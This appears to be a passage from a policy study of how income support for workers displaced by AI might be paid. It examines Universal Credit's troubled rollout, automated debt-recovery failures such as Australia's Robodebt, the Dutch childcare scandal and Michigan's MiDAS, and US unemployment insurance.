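Equal payments can move this fast because the government needs only a list of living residents and somewhere to send the money. It does not need to know what people earned, why they left a job or whether they are looking for another. In 2020 American unemployment offices had to check such facts for each claim, and some claims took months. Keeping the list still takes work, and Alaskans must apply every year to prove that they live there. On 1 October 2026 the state paid online applicants who had chosen direct deposit, and three weeks later it began paying those who had filed on paper, according to the Alaska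 Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026).

The United States has no complete list of residents and their bank accounts. Tax returns are the nearest substitute, but people who go years without earnings often stop filing them. If AI put millions of people out of work permanently, a government that relied on tax returns would gradually lose track of the people who most needed the money.

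## Universal Credit: merging six British benefits into one

A floor that depends on income requires officials to track what each household earns, what rent it pays and who lives there. Most governments would also have to fit such a floor around the benefits they already run. Britain has spent more than 15 years replacing six of its benefits with one, called Universal Credit. More than 8 million people now claim it, according to UK Parliament's *Abolition of Legacy Benefits* (2026). *From disaster to completion* (Timmins, 2026) recounts the project for the Institute for Government, a London think tank, drawing on interviews with people who ran it.

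### One payment with one withdrawal rate

In 2010 a low-income British household might claim Income Support, Jobseeker's Allowance, Employment and Support Allowance (for people whose health limits their work), Housing Benefit, Child Tax Credit or Working Tax Credit, often several at once. The Department for Work and Pensions, the tax authority HMRC and local councils split responsibility for them. Staff needed answers to 169 questions to decide whether a single parent qualified for Income Support, and their guidance on benefit rules ran to 8,000 pages.

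Each benefit had its own means test, so a worker who earned an extra pound could lose some tax credit and some Housing Benefit and also pay tax on that pound. In the worst cases, the worker kept only 4p or 5p. Most single parents gained little from a job until they worked 16 hours a week, when tax credits began. If the job then ended, the council had to recalculate Housing Benefit again, which deterred some people from taking work.

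Iain Duncan Smith, who became work and pensions secretary in May 2010, wanted people to be better off working even a few hours. His plan merged the six benefits into one monthly payment per household with a single withdrawal rate, which the British call a taper. Universal Credit works much like the negative income tax described earlier, except that the payment shrinks with take-home pay rather than gross earnings.

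A household's maximum award is a standard allowance plus amounts for rent, children and poor health. Some claimants, mainly parents and people with health conditions, can earn a set amount before their payments start to fall.

Duncan Smith's advisers had proposed a withdrawal rate of 55%. The Treasury, which was cutting benefit spending after the financial crisis, set it at 65%. A worker who paid tax lost 32p of an extra pound to income tax and National Insurance (the British payroll tax), then 65% of the remaining 68p in reduced benefit. That left about 24p. The government cut the rate to 63% in 2017 and 55% in 2021, and the same worker now keeps about 32p.

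The merger left out help with council tax, a local property tax. Ministers handed that help to councils, cut its funding by £500 million and let each council write its own rules, so some claimants still face a second means test on the same earnings.

### Why officials count pay every month

Any income-tested benefit must measure income over some period. Officials have to reassess people constantly if the period is short, but earnings can change a lot before anyone adjusts the payment if it is long.

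The tax credits that Britain introduced in 2003 were calculated on a full year's income. HMRC paid a provisional amount, usually based on the previous year's income, and worked out the correct figure after the year had ended. A parent who found a better job in June might keep receiving the old amount until the following spring and then learn that she owed hundreds of pounds. Claimants were supposed to report big changes, but many did not realize this. HMRC ignored the first £2,500 of any rise in income but still overpaid £2.2 billion in the first year.

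When calculating tax credits, the government ignored income rises up to a limit, which it raised to £25,000 in 2006. This eased the problem of overpayments but did not solve it, and by 2010 they stood at £9 billion. HMRC was used to collecting money once a year from people with steady incomes. The people it was now paying had little or no savings, and their jobs, rents and relationships could change within weeks.

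The designers of Universal Credit nearly gave up on a single benefit because it was hard to keep payments in line with claimants' changing earnings. Timmins credits the idea's revival to their discovery that HMRC was about to start collecting pay data from employers every month. The department could use that data to adjust each household's payment monthly without asking claimants what they had earned. American employers report pay only once a quarter, so the United States would have to build a monthly reporting system before introducing a national negative income tax, or accept yearly reconciliation.

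### A start date nobody could justify

Ministers announced in November 2010 that the first claims would begin in October 2013 and that all 8 million households would have moved by October 2017. Officials later could not explain to the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, how the department had chosen the start date. David Freud, a former banker who became the minister in charge of the details, had estimated in 2007 that a new benefit system would take at least eight years.

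Duncan Smith says civil servants gave him the timetable. The civil servants and his own adviser, Stephen Brien, say he needed the system running before the 2015 election so that a new government could not easily cancel it. Their explanation is more convincing because it accounts for the missing calculations. Supporters of an income floor for displaced workers would face the same temptation to have it running before the next election.

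The department began building software as soon as it had published the plan, but Parliament did not pass the law until March 2012 or the detailed rules until March 2013, about six months before the first claims were due. While ministers were still settling the rules, 1,000 people in three cities were at one point developing the system, with programmers in India writing much of the code. The Cabinet Office had also told departments to build software in small pieces and test each one with users, which the department had never done. Meanwhile, the department was cutting its running costs by 26% and managing 11 other major projects.

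British government projects have a "senior responsible owner", one official who answers for the whole project. Universal Credit had five in its first four years. Two of them retired because of ill health and one died in post.

The people who could act on bad news also did not hear it. The National Audit Office described a "good news" culture that discouraged staff from discussing risks. In July 2012, just after government inspectors had judged core parts of the project undeliverable, the department's annual report described the work as having "progressed well". In January 2013 the inspectors carried out a deeper two-week review and promised staff anonymity. Some staff burst into tears, relieved that they could finally tell someone. The inspectors concluded that the system was not secure enough to put online.

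In February 2013 ministers stopped the project and restarted it almost from scratch. The public learned of this in September, when the National Audit Office published its findings. On the same day Duncan Smith told the House of Commons that Universal Credit would be delivered on time and on budget.

Early in 2014 fewer than 5,000 people were receiving Universal Credit, compared with almost a million in the original plan. Most were single, childless, unemployed men under 25, the easiest cases to handle. By the end of that year the department had written off or reduced the value of £130 million of software. This was a small part of the project's eventual cost, and the delay did more damage than the lost money.

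### How the design hurt claimants

Duncan Smith wanted the benefit to feel like a monthly salary, so that unemployed people would get used to budgeting by the month, as most employees do. Officials therefore wait a month to see what a new claimant earns and take another week to process the payment. Someone who claims on 1 March gets their first payment around 7 April. Until early 2018 the chancellor added another unpaid week, purely to save money. Under the old system, jobseekers typically received their first payment within two weeks.

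In practice some people waited longer. In 2017 the department admitted it was paying only 80% of new claims in full and on time, and the charity Citizens Advice said waits of 10 or 12 weeks were not unusual. Rent arrears rose, some tenants lost their homes, and food banks reported more demand in each area as the benefit was introduced. In 2018 the National Audit Office found four in ten claimants on the new online system were in financial difficulty. Many people had also struggled on the old benefits, and the office had no comparison with them, so the figure cannot show how much of the hardship the new system caused.

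The department responded to the five-week wait by offering new claimants a loan of up to a full month's award, which they can repay over as long as two years. Someone who borrows a full £900 award and repays it over 24 months loses £37.50 a month. The loan gets people through the wait but leaves them with less money while they repay it.

Monthly assessment also works badly for some workers who are not paid monthly. About a quarter of British employees are paid weekly, fortnightly or every four weeks, and the share is probably higher among people on Universal Credit. For example, a claimant might bring home £800 every four weeks and have a maximum award of £1,000. In a normal month her benefit falls by 55% of her pay, or £440, so she gets £560 on top of her pay, a total of £1,360. Once a year she is paid twice in one month, so her benefit falls by £880 and her next payment is £120. That payment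 arrives when she is back to one pay packet, so she has £920 to live on that month.

She receives the right amount over the year and can ask the department for an adjustment, but a household with no savings can't wait for the payments to even out. Tax credits paid a steady amount but could leave people with a large debt. Universal Credit avoids most of that debt by making payments less steady, and any floor that follows earnings closely will have the same problem.

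Many claimants also receive less than their award because the department deducts money they owe. When households moved from tax credits to Universal Credit, HMRC transferred their debts for unrecovered overpayments to the department. About 80% of these claimants had such debts, averaging £1,222 each, according to the National Audit Office's *Progress in implementing Universal Credit* (2024). Many had forgotten the debt or never understood it, because HMRC had tried to collect it through income tax and they earned too little to pay any.

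The department once deducted up to 40% of a claimant's benefit each month and now takes at most 15% in ordinary cases. In August 2025, 45% of claimants had money deducted. Under the old benefits, officials generally did not reclaim money they had overpaid by their own mistake, but under Universal Credit they do. A legislature that set an income floor would need to decide whether deductions for debts, including debts to the government, could take people below it.

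### Rebuilding from 24 claimants

After the 2013 reset, the department ran two versions of Universal Credit side by side. Staff kept using the original software for simple cases, doing many steps by hand, and learned how claimants and Jobcentres coped with the new benefit. Meanwhile, a small team began building a secure online system from scratch.

The new system opened in one part of Sutton, in south London, in November 2014. It had 24 claimants, and more than 100 people monitored them and the software. Fifteen months passed before every Jobcentre in Sutton accepted all types of claim. The department then added Jobcentres across the country in batches of five. The first quarter of Jobcentres took three years and the rest took nine months, because by then staff had encountered most of the problems.

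The department also hired its own engineers and built a system in-house for the first time in 20 years. The engineers worked alongside the officials who wrote the rules, and could fix problems without negotiating a contract change.

Neil Couling became the sixth senior responsible owner in September 2014 and stayed for about a decade, under ten secretaries of state. He had run the Jobcentres and had worked on the idea of a single benefit from the start. An independent chair took over the project's board, which reviewed the owner's plans and which the owner had previously chaired himself. Timmins considers Couling's long tenure crucial. That seems right, but the software, the timetable and the supervision changed at about the same time, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

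Cuts also helped Universal Credit survive. In 2015 the chancellor made it about £4 billion a year less generous than planned. Parliament blocked a matching cut to tax credits, so the new benefit became cheaper than the ones it was replacing, and the Treasury, which had resisted the project, now wanted it finished. Repeated cuts like this helped drive Duncan Smith to resign in 2016. Labour promised to scrap Universal Credit in its 2019 manifesto but only to review it in 2024, by which time most of the old system was closing.

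### The surge of 2020

Between 1 March and 26 May 2020 people made 2.4 million new claims, and the rate of claims peaked at 18 times the normal level. The department moved 10,000 staff onto Universal Credit, mostly working from home. Its telephone lines received 2.2 million calls in one day, so it asked people not to ring and promised to call them instead. The website slowed but never crashed, and the department says it made about 93% of payments on time.

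The government also raised the benefit by £20 a week, announcing the increase on 20 March and paying it from 6 April. People still on the old benefits did not get the extra money, because changing the amount safely on those aging computers would have taken many months.

This is good evidence that an income-tested benefit can absorb a sudden wave of lost jobs, as the timing test requires. But "on time" still meant five weeks after the claim unless the person took a loan. The government's furlough scheme was also paying most of the wages of millions of workers who would otherwise have needed help. And Universal Credit had been running in some form for seven years, since 2013. A government that began building a similar system only when AI layoffs started would not have those years to prepare.

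To process claims quickly, the department suspended some checks on identity and circumstances. The share of Universal Credit spending overpaid through fraud or error then rose from 9.4% in 2019–20 to a peak of 14.7% in 2021–22, a figure a minister gave in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 14th May 2026* (2026). Spending was about £40 billion in the peak year, so the increase of 5.3 percentage points came to roughly £2 billion. In 2024 a court jailed five members of a Bulgarian gang who had taken more than £53 million through thousands of false claims.

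### Nine years late

Ministers set a new finishing date again and again:

| When they set it | Planned finish | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | October 2017 | Original plan |
| 2015 | 2019 | The online system was taking longer to build |
| 2016 | March 2022 | New benefit cuts required software rewrites |
| After the pandemic | March 2025 | Development had stopped during Covid |
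| November 2022 | 2028 | Delay would save nearly £1 billion |
| November 2025 | March 2026 | Recent transfers had gone smoothly |
| March 2026 | Summer 2026 | Some vulnerable people had not yet moved |

In 2022, ministers delayed moving sick and disabled people from Employment and Support Allowance to Universal Credit to save money, not because of software problems. About half of them would have received around £130 a month more on Universal Credit. The government later abandoned the delay.

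In December 2023 the department estimated that putting Universal Credit in place would cost about £2.9 billion, £912 million (45%) more than it had planned in 2018. Inflation, anti-fraud measures and delay explain most of the increase. The department estimates that Universal Credit cost £349 million less to run in 2022–23 than the old benefits would have, and it expects to save more than £580 million a year once the move is complete. At that rate the savings would cover the cost in about five years. The project cost less than 4% of what Universal Credit paid out in 2025–26, so money was a smaller obstacle than time and skill.

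Merging the benefits also changed how much people received. The Institute for Fiscal Studies estimated in 2024 that nearly half of households gained and nearly a third lost compared with the old rules. More than a fifth lost at least £2,000 a year. These figures are modeled, and some of the losers never received the old amount. To avoid any losses, ministers would have had to pay each household the higher of its old and new amounts, which would have cost many billions.

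The government topped up the payments of people it told to move to Universal Credit, so that nobody lost money on the day they moved. The top-up shrinks as other parts of the award rise, and it can end if a claimant moves in with a partner or separates from one. In October 2026 an MP asked how many people with this protection were now worse off in real terms, and the Department for Work and Pensions replied that it had made no assessment (UK Parliament, *Universal Credit*, 2026).

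### How often it pays the wrong amount

Ministers had expected a single benefit that used automatic pay data to reduce fraud and error. In 2025–26 the Department for Work and Pensions overpaid 8.5% of Universal Credit spending, or £6.7 billion, according to its *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026). The department attributes 6.8 percentage points of this to fraud, 0.9 to claimants' mistakes and 0.8 to its own. Of every 100 claims, about 21 were overpaid and 2 underpaid.

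Ministers point out that the rate has fallen by more than two fifths from its peak and is below its pre-pandemic level. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) also finds that it is the lowest since the full rollout. The department's statisticians estimate that the rate was 9.5% the year before, but say the fall since then could be due to chance because they estimate these rates from a sample of claims. For the 38th year running, the auditors did not give a clean audit opinion on the department's benefit spending.

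It is hard to judge whether the merger reduced error overall. The large year-end overpayments of tax credits have gone, but some of the same problems now arise in Universal Credit among claimants who used to receive tax credits.

Overpayments make up only 0.2% of State Pension spending. The pension depends on age and contribution record, whereas Universal Credit depends on earnings, savings and who lives in the home. Undeclared earnings, savings and partners account for over 60% of the money lost to fraud, and employers' monthly reports don't cover cash-in-hand pay, savings or a partner who has moved in. A payment to every resident would not require any of this information, so its error rate would probably be closer to the pension's. The department now uses machine learning to flag suspicious claims, although automated checks in other countries have led to false accusations.

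### The 241,064 households that did not claim

The department sent each household a letter with a deadline of about three months to make a new claim, although it could have transferred everyone automatically. By the end of March 2026 it had written to 1,822,374 households, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Completing the move to Universal Credit* (2026). Of these, 241,064 (13%), with about 360,000 people in them, did not claim, and their old benefits stopped.

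The department had assumed that 3% would not claim. By late 2023 the actual share was 21%, and nearly all of these households had received only tax credits. Some no longer qualified, because tax credits had no limit on savings and Universal Credit excludes anyone with £16,000 or more. People with small awards were the most likely to drop out, and some did not want to deal with a Jobcentre. Researchers interviewed 30 claimants, some of whom thought that the letter did not apply to them or that the department would move them automatically.

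Few people complained, and one large advice organization told Timmins that it had expected thousands of calls that never came. This suggests that many households lost little, though a family that wrongly believes it doesn't qualify has no reason to complain. The National Audit Office warned that the department had little positive evidence that people were getting what they were entitled to. Nobody has published how many of the 241,064 households could still have claimed, so how much they lost in the move is unknown.

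Most claimants on Employment and Support Allowance did move. The Department for Work and Pensions rang them, visited some at home and gave them dedicated staff, and in most groups 94% to 99% claimed, according to its *220,000 vulnerable customers given personalised support to move to Universal Credit*. The help probably mattered, though only 40% of the calls reached anyone. These claimants also had far more to lose than a family with a small tax credit, so comparing the two groups' claim rates is not a fair test of home visits.

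People who missed the deadline and claimed later lost their right to the top-up. Benefit advisers also found that officials had told some of these claimants to restart their health assessments, which meant lower payments and a duty to prepare for work in the meantime. The department has since confirmed that these claimants should get the health payment from the start of a later claim, according to *ESA claimants who fail to migrate to universal credit by final deadline* (2026) by NAWRA, an association of welfare rights advisers.

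Others had moved to Universal Credit because officials wrongly ended their old benefits. When they won their appeals, the rules did not let them go back, even if Universal Credit paid them less. Parallel Parliament reports that the government opened a compensation scheme in May 2026, six years after a court ruling on such cases.

### The last closures in 2026

Tax credits ended in April 2025, and Income Support and the means-tested Jobseeker's Allowance ended on 31 March 2026 (Markson, 2026, *Universal Credit migration deadline extended as transition nears end*). The department had planned to close the other two benefits on the same day but gave claimants three more months.

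According to Osborne's *Income-related ESA* (2026), the law ended almost all remaining awards of means-tested Employment and Support Allowance, and most working-age Housing Benefit, on 1 July 2026. It exempted people who cannot manage their own affairs and have, or are likely to need, an appointee to claim for them. The government has promised to set an end date for their awards when it is safe to do so. Housing Benefit also continues for people in temporary or supported accommodation, whose rents Universal Credit does not cover.

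### Did more people work?

Universal Credit made taking a job more worthwhile. The Institute for Fiscal Studies estimates that under the old rules a quarter of people who started work would have lost at least 70% of their pay to tax and withdrawn benefits. Almost nobody loses that much now. The effect on people already in work is more mixed. The share who lose at least 70p of an extra pound has fallen from 26% to 9%, but more now lose between 20p and 40p, and the average loss has barely changed. The reform strengthened the incentive to take a small job more than the incentive to go full-time.

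The evidence on employment comes from early 2018, when new claimants in some areas went onto Universal Credit while those in other areas still got the old benefits. The department compared the two groups over the six months after their claims. Single people without children were 2 percentage points more likely to have worked at some point if they were on Universal Credit than if they were on the old benefits, and single parents were 5 points more likely.

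These gains look real but modest. The Finnish trial also had a small effect, though it greatly increased the reward for work. The measure counts a person who worked briefly the same as one who found a lasting job, so a benefit designed to make a few hours of work worthwhile could raise the measure without raising total hours by much. There is little evidence that such small jobs have led to bigger ones.

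Nevertheless, the department estimated in 2022 that Universal Credit would be worth £10.4 billion a year to the country, including £6.1 billion from extra employment and its effect on output. The studies behind the estimate followed people for six months, which is a short period to support so large a figure.

Because Universal Credit tops up pay from small jobs, the government also has a reason to push people to earn more. A single person who earns less than 18 hours' pay a week at the minimum wage may have to look for more work or lose benefit. About 400,000 working claimants could face this requirement. The department does not publish separate figures for the penalties it imposes on them, so the effect of those penalties is unclear.

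*What's gone wrong with welfare?* (Gregg, 2026) reports that 8.4 million people were in families on Universal Credit in May 2026, and 5.2 million of them were out of work. *Breaking Free* (McKnight and Kayitale, 2026) found that roughly half of people on means-tested benefits were still on them a year later. Many claimants are too ill to work, and the number with no duty to look for a job rose partly because the Department for Work and Pensions had just moved people over from Employment and Support Allowance, so these figures don't prove, as critics claim, that the benefit traps people.

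Since the 2018 comparison, the withdrawal rate has fallen to 55%, which should have strengthened the reward for work. Researchers can't repeat the comparison to measure the effect, because new claimants can no longer get the old benefits.

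## Automated systems that wrongly demanded money back

Every income-tested benefit overpays some people, and a government has to find them to get the money back. Computers can do this cheaply by comparing benefit files with tax, payroll or travel records for thousands of people at a time. In Australia, the Netherlands, Michigan and Britain, officials relied too heavily on such searches or on rigid rules for recovering money. Together they demanded money from, or stopped paying, roughly half a million people without a proper basis.

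### Australia: a year's pay spread over 26 fortnights

Australian benefit claimants report their income every fortnight, and their benefit for that fortnight shrinks if they earned more than a small amount. In July 2015 the government began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, that compared these reports with tax office records. The records gave a total for a longer period, often a whole year, and the scheme's computers divided it evenly, as if the person had earned the same amount every fortnight.

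A hypothetical worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, loses the job, and claims benefit from January to June. The Australian tax year starts in July, so the tax records show A$26,000 for the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. In this example, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly earnings above A$100.

| Each fortnight | July to December | January to June |
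|---|---|---|
| Real earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings the system assumed | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit the worker received | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on real earnings | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on assumed earnings | No claim to check | A$50 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Over the 13 fortnights on benefit, the apparent debt comes to A$5,850. The worker reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

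The system often averaged pay over the employment dates the employer had given, according to passages of the royal commission's report republished by the lobby group Self-Employed Australia. Accurate dates would have protected the worker in the table, but not a casual worker who earned A$2,000 in one fortnight and nothing in the next, because the system would still have counted A$1,000 of earnings in the second.

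Few of the people the scheme checked had steady earnings. An analysis for the royal commission, summarized on Austaxpolicy, found that only about 5% of people who had earnings while on the main unemployment benefit had a stable income over the year, as did fewer than 3% of those on youth payments.

When the records disagreed, the system sent the claimant a letter asking for an explanation. If the claimant did not answer, or the payslips and bank statements were not enough, the system raised a debt using the averaged figure. Some letters asked about periods years earlier.

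Deanna Amato, much like the worker in the table, had worked full-time for half a tax year and then claimed a student benefit. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019), the government sent letters to her old address, added a penalty when she did not reply, and seized her tax refund. It said she owed A$2,754. After she sued, officials recalculated the overpayment as A$1.48 (Victoria Legal Aid, 2019). In November 2019 the government conceded in her case that the debt was invalid.

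The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each, and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court's judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The government withdrew the debts and promised refunds. Some people who objected to the first settlement described anxiety, hardship and suicidal thoughts, and one mother told the court that her son had taken his own life after receiving a demand.

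In 2014 government lawyers advised that averaging might not comply with the law, but the proposal that went to the cabinet in 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. By the end of May 2017 a tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 cases. The government did not appeal these decisions to a court, and it kept using averaging.

A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). It referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of them, both officials, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled colleagues who were preparing the 2015 proposal, and the other had misled the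 ombudsman, who cleared the scheme in 2017. *Operation Myrtleford* found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Scott Morrison, the responsible minister in 2015 and later prime minister.

In June 2026 the court approved A$475 million in further compensation, on top of A$112 million from the first settlement. About 125,000 people had registered for a share, and the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, payments for people who need an individual assessment should start in mid-2028. That is more than eight years after the scheme ended.

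### The Netherlands: losing everything over a small shortfall

The Dutch tax authority pays parents much of the cost of childcare in advance, with a larger share for lower earners, and checks the claim after the year has ended. For years it held that parents who could not prove they had paid their own share in full had no right to any of the benefit.

Suppose a year's childcare cost €10,000 and the state covered 90%, leaving the parent to pay €1,000. If she paid only €800, the provider received €9,800. With a proportionate rule, she would have kept 90% of that, or €8,820, and repaid €180, but the all-or-nothing rule meant she had to repay the whole €9,000. A missing signature could have the same result. Families with several years of claims could owe tens of thousands of euros, and officials refused ordinary repayment plans to parents they judged to have acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

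From 2013 the tax authority also used a self-learning model to rank claims by their risk of error. Staff examined the highest-scoring claims without knowing what had raised the score. The model's inputs included whether the parent had Dutch nationality, and the data protection regulator later fined the tax authority for using nationality unlawfully. The scores helped determine which families were checked, and the all-or-nothing rule turned small errors into huge debts.

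Appeals seldom helped, because the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the strict rule until October 2019. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice", and Mark Rutte's government resigned the following month. The state has since recognized more than 30,000 parents as victims and promised each at least €30,000.

Shorten (2021), then an Australian opposition politician, contrasted the Dutch government's resignation with Australia, where no minister had lost a job over Robodebt. The contrast is weaker than it sounds because the Dutch government resigned two months before a scheduled election, which Rutte won, and he led the next government.

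### Michigan: fraud findings without a human check

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to look for fraud. When an employer's records did not match a claimant's, the system sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer used. If the claimant did not answer within about ten days, the system could record fraud automatically. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefit. MiDAS also searched claims from as early as 2007.

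People who sued the state alleged that MiDAS spread pay evenly across each quarter. Someone who earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, and was then laid off, would appear to have earned about $460 a week while claiming benefits. This is Robodebt's error over a shorter period. A national negative income tax that relied on employers' quarterly reports would face the same problem.

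The most quoted error rate for Michigan's unemployment fraud findings is 93%. This figure comes from the state's initial review, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017), and applies to findings that no person had checked, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. In another group of about 28,000 cases, the state's unemployment agency reversed 47.5% of those it had reviewed by May 2017 (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017)).

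Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) reports that the finished review covered 62,784 cases and 49,910 people and led to $20.8 million in refunds. It also reports that 85% of findings were reversed, but that figure appears to cover only the 40,195 cases that the computer decided alone. In the other 22,589, where staff had played some part, the agency still reversed about 44%, so human involvement may have halved the error rate.

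The state had seized people's wages and tax refunds to collect these debts. Claimants sued in 2015, and in 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that they could seek damages. The state then agreed to pay $20 million. A judge gave final approval in January 2024, according to Bridge Michigan (2024). By then, some of the accused had waited more than ten years.

### Britain: families wrongly marked as emigrants

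Child Benefit pays British parents £27.05 a week for a first child and £17.90 for each further child. HMRC does not test income before paying, but the family normally has to live in Britain. Parents seldom have to confirm that they still live there until the child turns 16, so a family that emigrates can keep receiving the money for years. In 2024 HMRC tried to find such families by checking claims against airline passenger data (National Audit Office, *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error*, 2026).

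These data are a poor guide to who has emigrated. They include people who booked a flight but never boarded, and HMRC did not at first use ferry or train records. A family that flew out of Belfast and came home through Dublin and across the land border seemed never to have returned. The Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not 'adequately consider' impact* (2026) mentions a family recorded as emigrating to Italy who had missed the flight because their child had a seizure at the departure gate.

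In the 2024 pilot, experienced staff first excluded parents whose payroll records showed that they still worked in Britain. HMRC suspended payments to the other 3,656 and found 61% of them ineligible. It regarded this as a strong result, but nearly four in ten of the families had wrongly lost their payments for a time.

When HMRC expanded the checks in August 2025, the experienced staff were unavailable and temporary workers replaced them. Operational staff dropped the payroll check at the start because they thought it was too complicated for the temporary workers. The search also grew from one year of travel to five, which HMRC noticed only later. HMRC suspended payments immediately and sent a 14-page letter with 73 questions to families linked to European travel, who were probably the majority.

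HMRC opened 23,794 of these cases. By late July 2026 it had found about 14,400 families eligible and 9,300 ineligible, according to a letter to Parliament from its chief executive, Marks (2026). In Northern Ireland, 744 of 826 were eligible. Some of the 9,300 may have been entitled to the money, because HMRC stops paying people who don't reply. Some of the 14,400 may have been ineligible, because HMRC began to accept confirmation by telephone without documents.

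HMRC reacted faster than the other three agencies. Within two to four weeks of the problems emerging, it brought back a simpler payroll check, apologized and began restoring payments. It told the auditors that staff had made every decision to suspend payment, so having a person approve each case did not prevent the errors.

### What the four systems had in common

All four agencies made claimants prove their innocence. Under Robodebt, a worker needed old payslips to show that she had not earned A$1,000 in a particular fortnight, although the government was claiming the debt. The agencies also acted against people who did not reply. Many innocent people don't answer official letters because they have moved, are ill or don't understand what they have to do. Failing to reply is common; in Britain, 241,064 households did not respond when told to claim Universal Credit.

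The data matching worked worst for people whose circumstances had changed, and displaced workers would be among them. If Ana lost her job on 1 July instead of 1 January, an averaging system would spread her half-year of salary across the whole year and count part of it as undeclared earnings during her time on benefits.

Savings targets made officials less likely to question the results. The Australian government expected large recoveries from Robodebt. Michigan's system was partly meant to raise revenue, according to the University of Michigan (2024), and the Dutch campaign against fraud had to pay for itself. HMRC forecast savings of £14 for every £1 it spent. Such forecasts count each stopped payment as a gain but leave out the harm to people falsely accused. HMRC tracked the money it saved but could not tell the auditors how long eligible families had waited for their payments to resume.

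The agencies also had too few people to correct mistakes. Michigan had no human check on its automatic findings, Dutch parents could wait more than a year for a decision on an objection, and HMRC handled over 22,500 calls about its checks. Australia's royal commission recommended more face-to-face help and more social workers.

### The case for checking

Governments still have to look for overpayments. Britain overpaid £6.7 billion of Universal Credit in 2025–26, and American states lost far more to fraud in pandemic unemployment benefits. Even HMRC's badly run checks found about 9,300 families who should not have been getting Child Benefit, saving £60 million by HMRC's estimate. If governments ignored such losses, voters would have good reason to doubt that an income floor was reaching the right people.

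Since March 2026, HMRC has used the same kind of travel data more carefully. Staff check payroll records first, and families get at least a month to reply before payments stop. In almost half of the roughly 650 cases closed by late July, the family proved ineligible, compared with 39% in the earlier round. Waiting a month costs HMRC about £195 in Child Benefit for a family with two children, and only if the family was not entitled to it. The new process will probably save less than the £350 million HMRC forecast in 2024, and some of the difference is the cost of treating eligible families properly.

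The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including that people have a clear way to challenge automated decisions, that agencies publish the rules their computers follow, and that the government restore a six-year limit on collecting old debts. With that limit, people would not have had to search for their oldest payslips.

### Would a payment without a means test avoid these errors?

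A UBI would avoid most of these errors, because officials would have no reason to make the comparisons behind Robodebt and MiDAS or to demand childcare receipts. Overpayments are about 2% of Child Benefit spending, compared with 8.5% for Universal Credit. But officials would still have to check that recipients were alive, lived in the country and were who they claimed to be. Child Benefit has no income test when a family claims it, and HMRC still stopped payments to thousands of eligible families.

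The tax that paid for the UBI would still depend on income. British families in which one partner earns more than £60,000 already repay some or all of their Child Benefit through the tax system. A yearly tax avoids Robodebt's particular error because it depends on total income for the year. At the 24% rate in the earlier UBI example, a worker who earned A$26,000 would owe A$6,240 whether she earned it in six months or twelve.

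With a UBI, people could still hide earnings, but the government would lose tax instead of overpaying benefits. The main gain is that officials' mistakes would be less likely to leave people with nothing. If the tax office overcharges Ben, he still has the rest of his salary and his UBI, whereas Ana may have nothing if a benefit office wrongly stops her means-tested payment. However, a freelancer who lost all her work could still owe tax on last year's earnings while living on her UBI, and the legislature would have to decide whether the tax office could take the debt from it.

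Tax authorities may be no gentler than benefit offices when they collect money. They ran the Dutch childcare payments and the British travel checks, and Australia and Michigan collected false debts by seizing tax refunds. A universal payment would therefore need its own legal protection. One model is HMRC's revised procedure. HMRC sends a first letter while payments continue, suspends them only if it gets no reply within a month, and allows another month before ending the claim.

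## Benefits for people who have lost their jobs

Paying only people who have lost work costs a government less than paying everyone. The United States has paid benefits to people who lose their jobs since the 1930s through unemployment insurance, which the Congressional Budget Office expects to cost about $43.5 billion in 2026 (*Unemployment Compensation and Trade Adjustment Assistance Program*, 2026). From 1962 to 2022 the country also ran a smaller program for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade. That program is the closest precedent for aid to workers displaced by AI.

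### Fifty-three programs

Each state runs its own unemployment insurance program, as do the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance*. Claimants must have earned enough over a recent 12-month period, lost their job through no fault of their own, and be looking for another. These rules exclude most self-employed people and young people who have never been hired.

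In July 2025, state caps on weekly benefits ranged from $235 in Mississippi to $1,051 in Massachusetts. Massachusetts would pay Ana $481 a week, half her old pay, while Mississippi would pay her $235, or $6,110 over 26 weeks. Benefits stop after 12 weeks in North Carolina and Tennessee, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *How Many Weeks of Unemployment Compensation Are Available?*

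Employers fund the benefits through payroll taxes. A company's state tax rate usually rises when more of its former workers claim benefits, which gives it a reason to dispute their claims. States that run out of money for benefits borrow from the federal government. Nineteen states and territories owed $34.1 billion by late 2020, and California still owed $18.7 billion in mid-2026.

Cooper-Ohm and Trachter (2026), in *Modelling Unemployment Insurance in the Real World*, calculated that the best benefit would replace 63% of pay for six months, not far above the usual 50%. They fitted their model to ordinary unemployment, so the result may not hold if AI permanently reduces the number of jobs.

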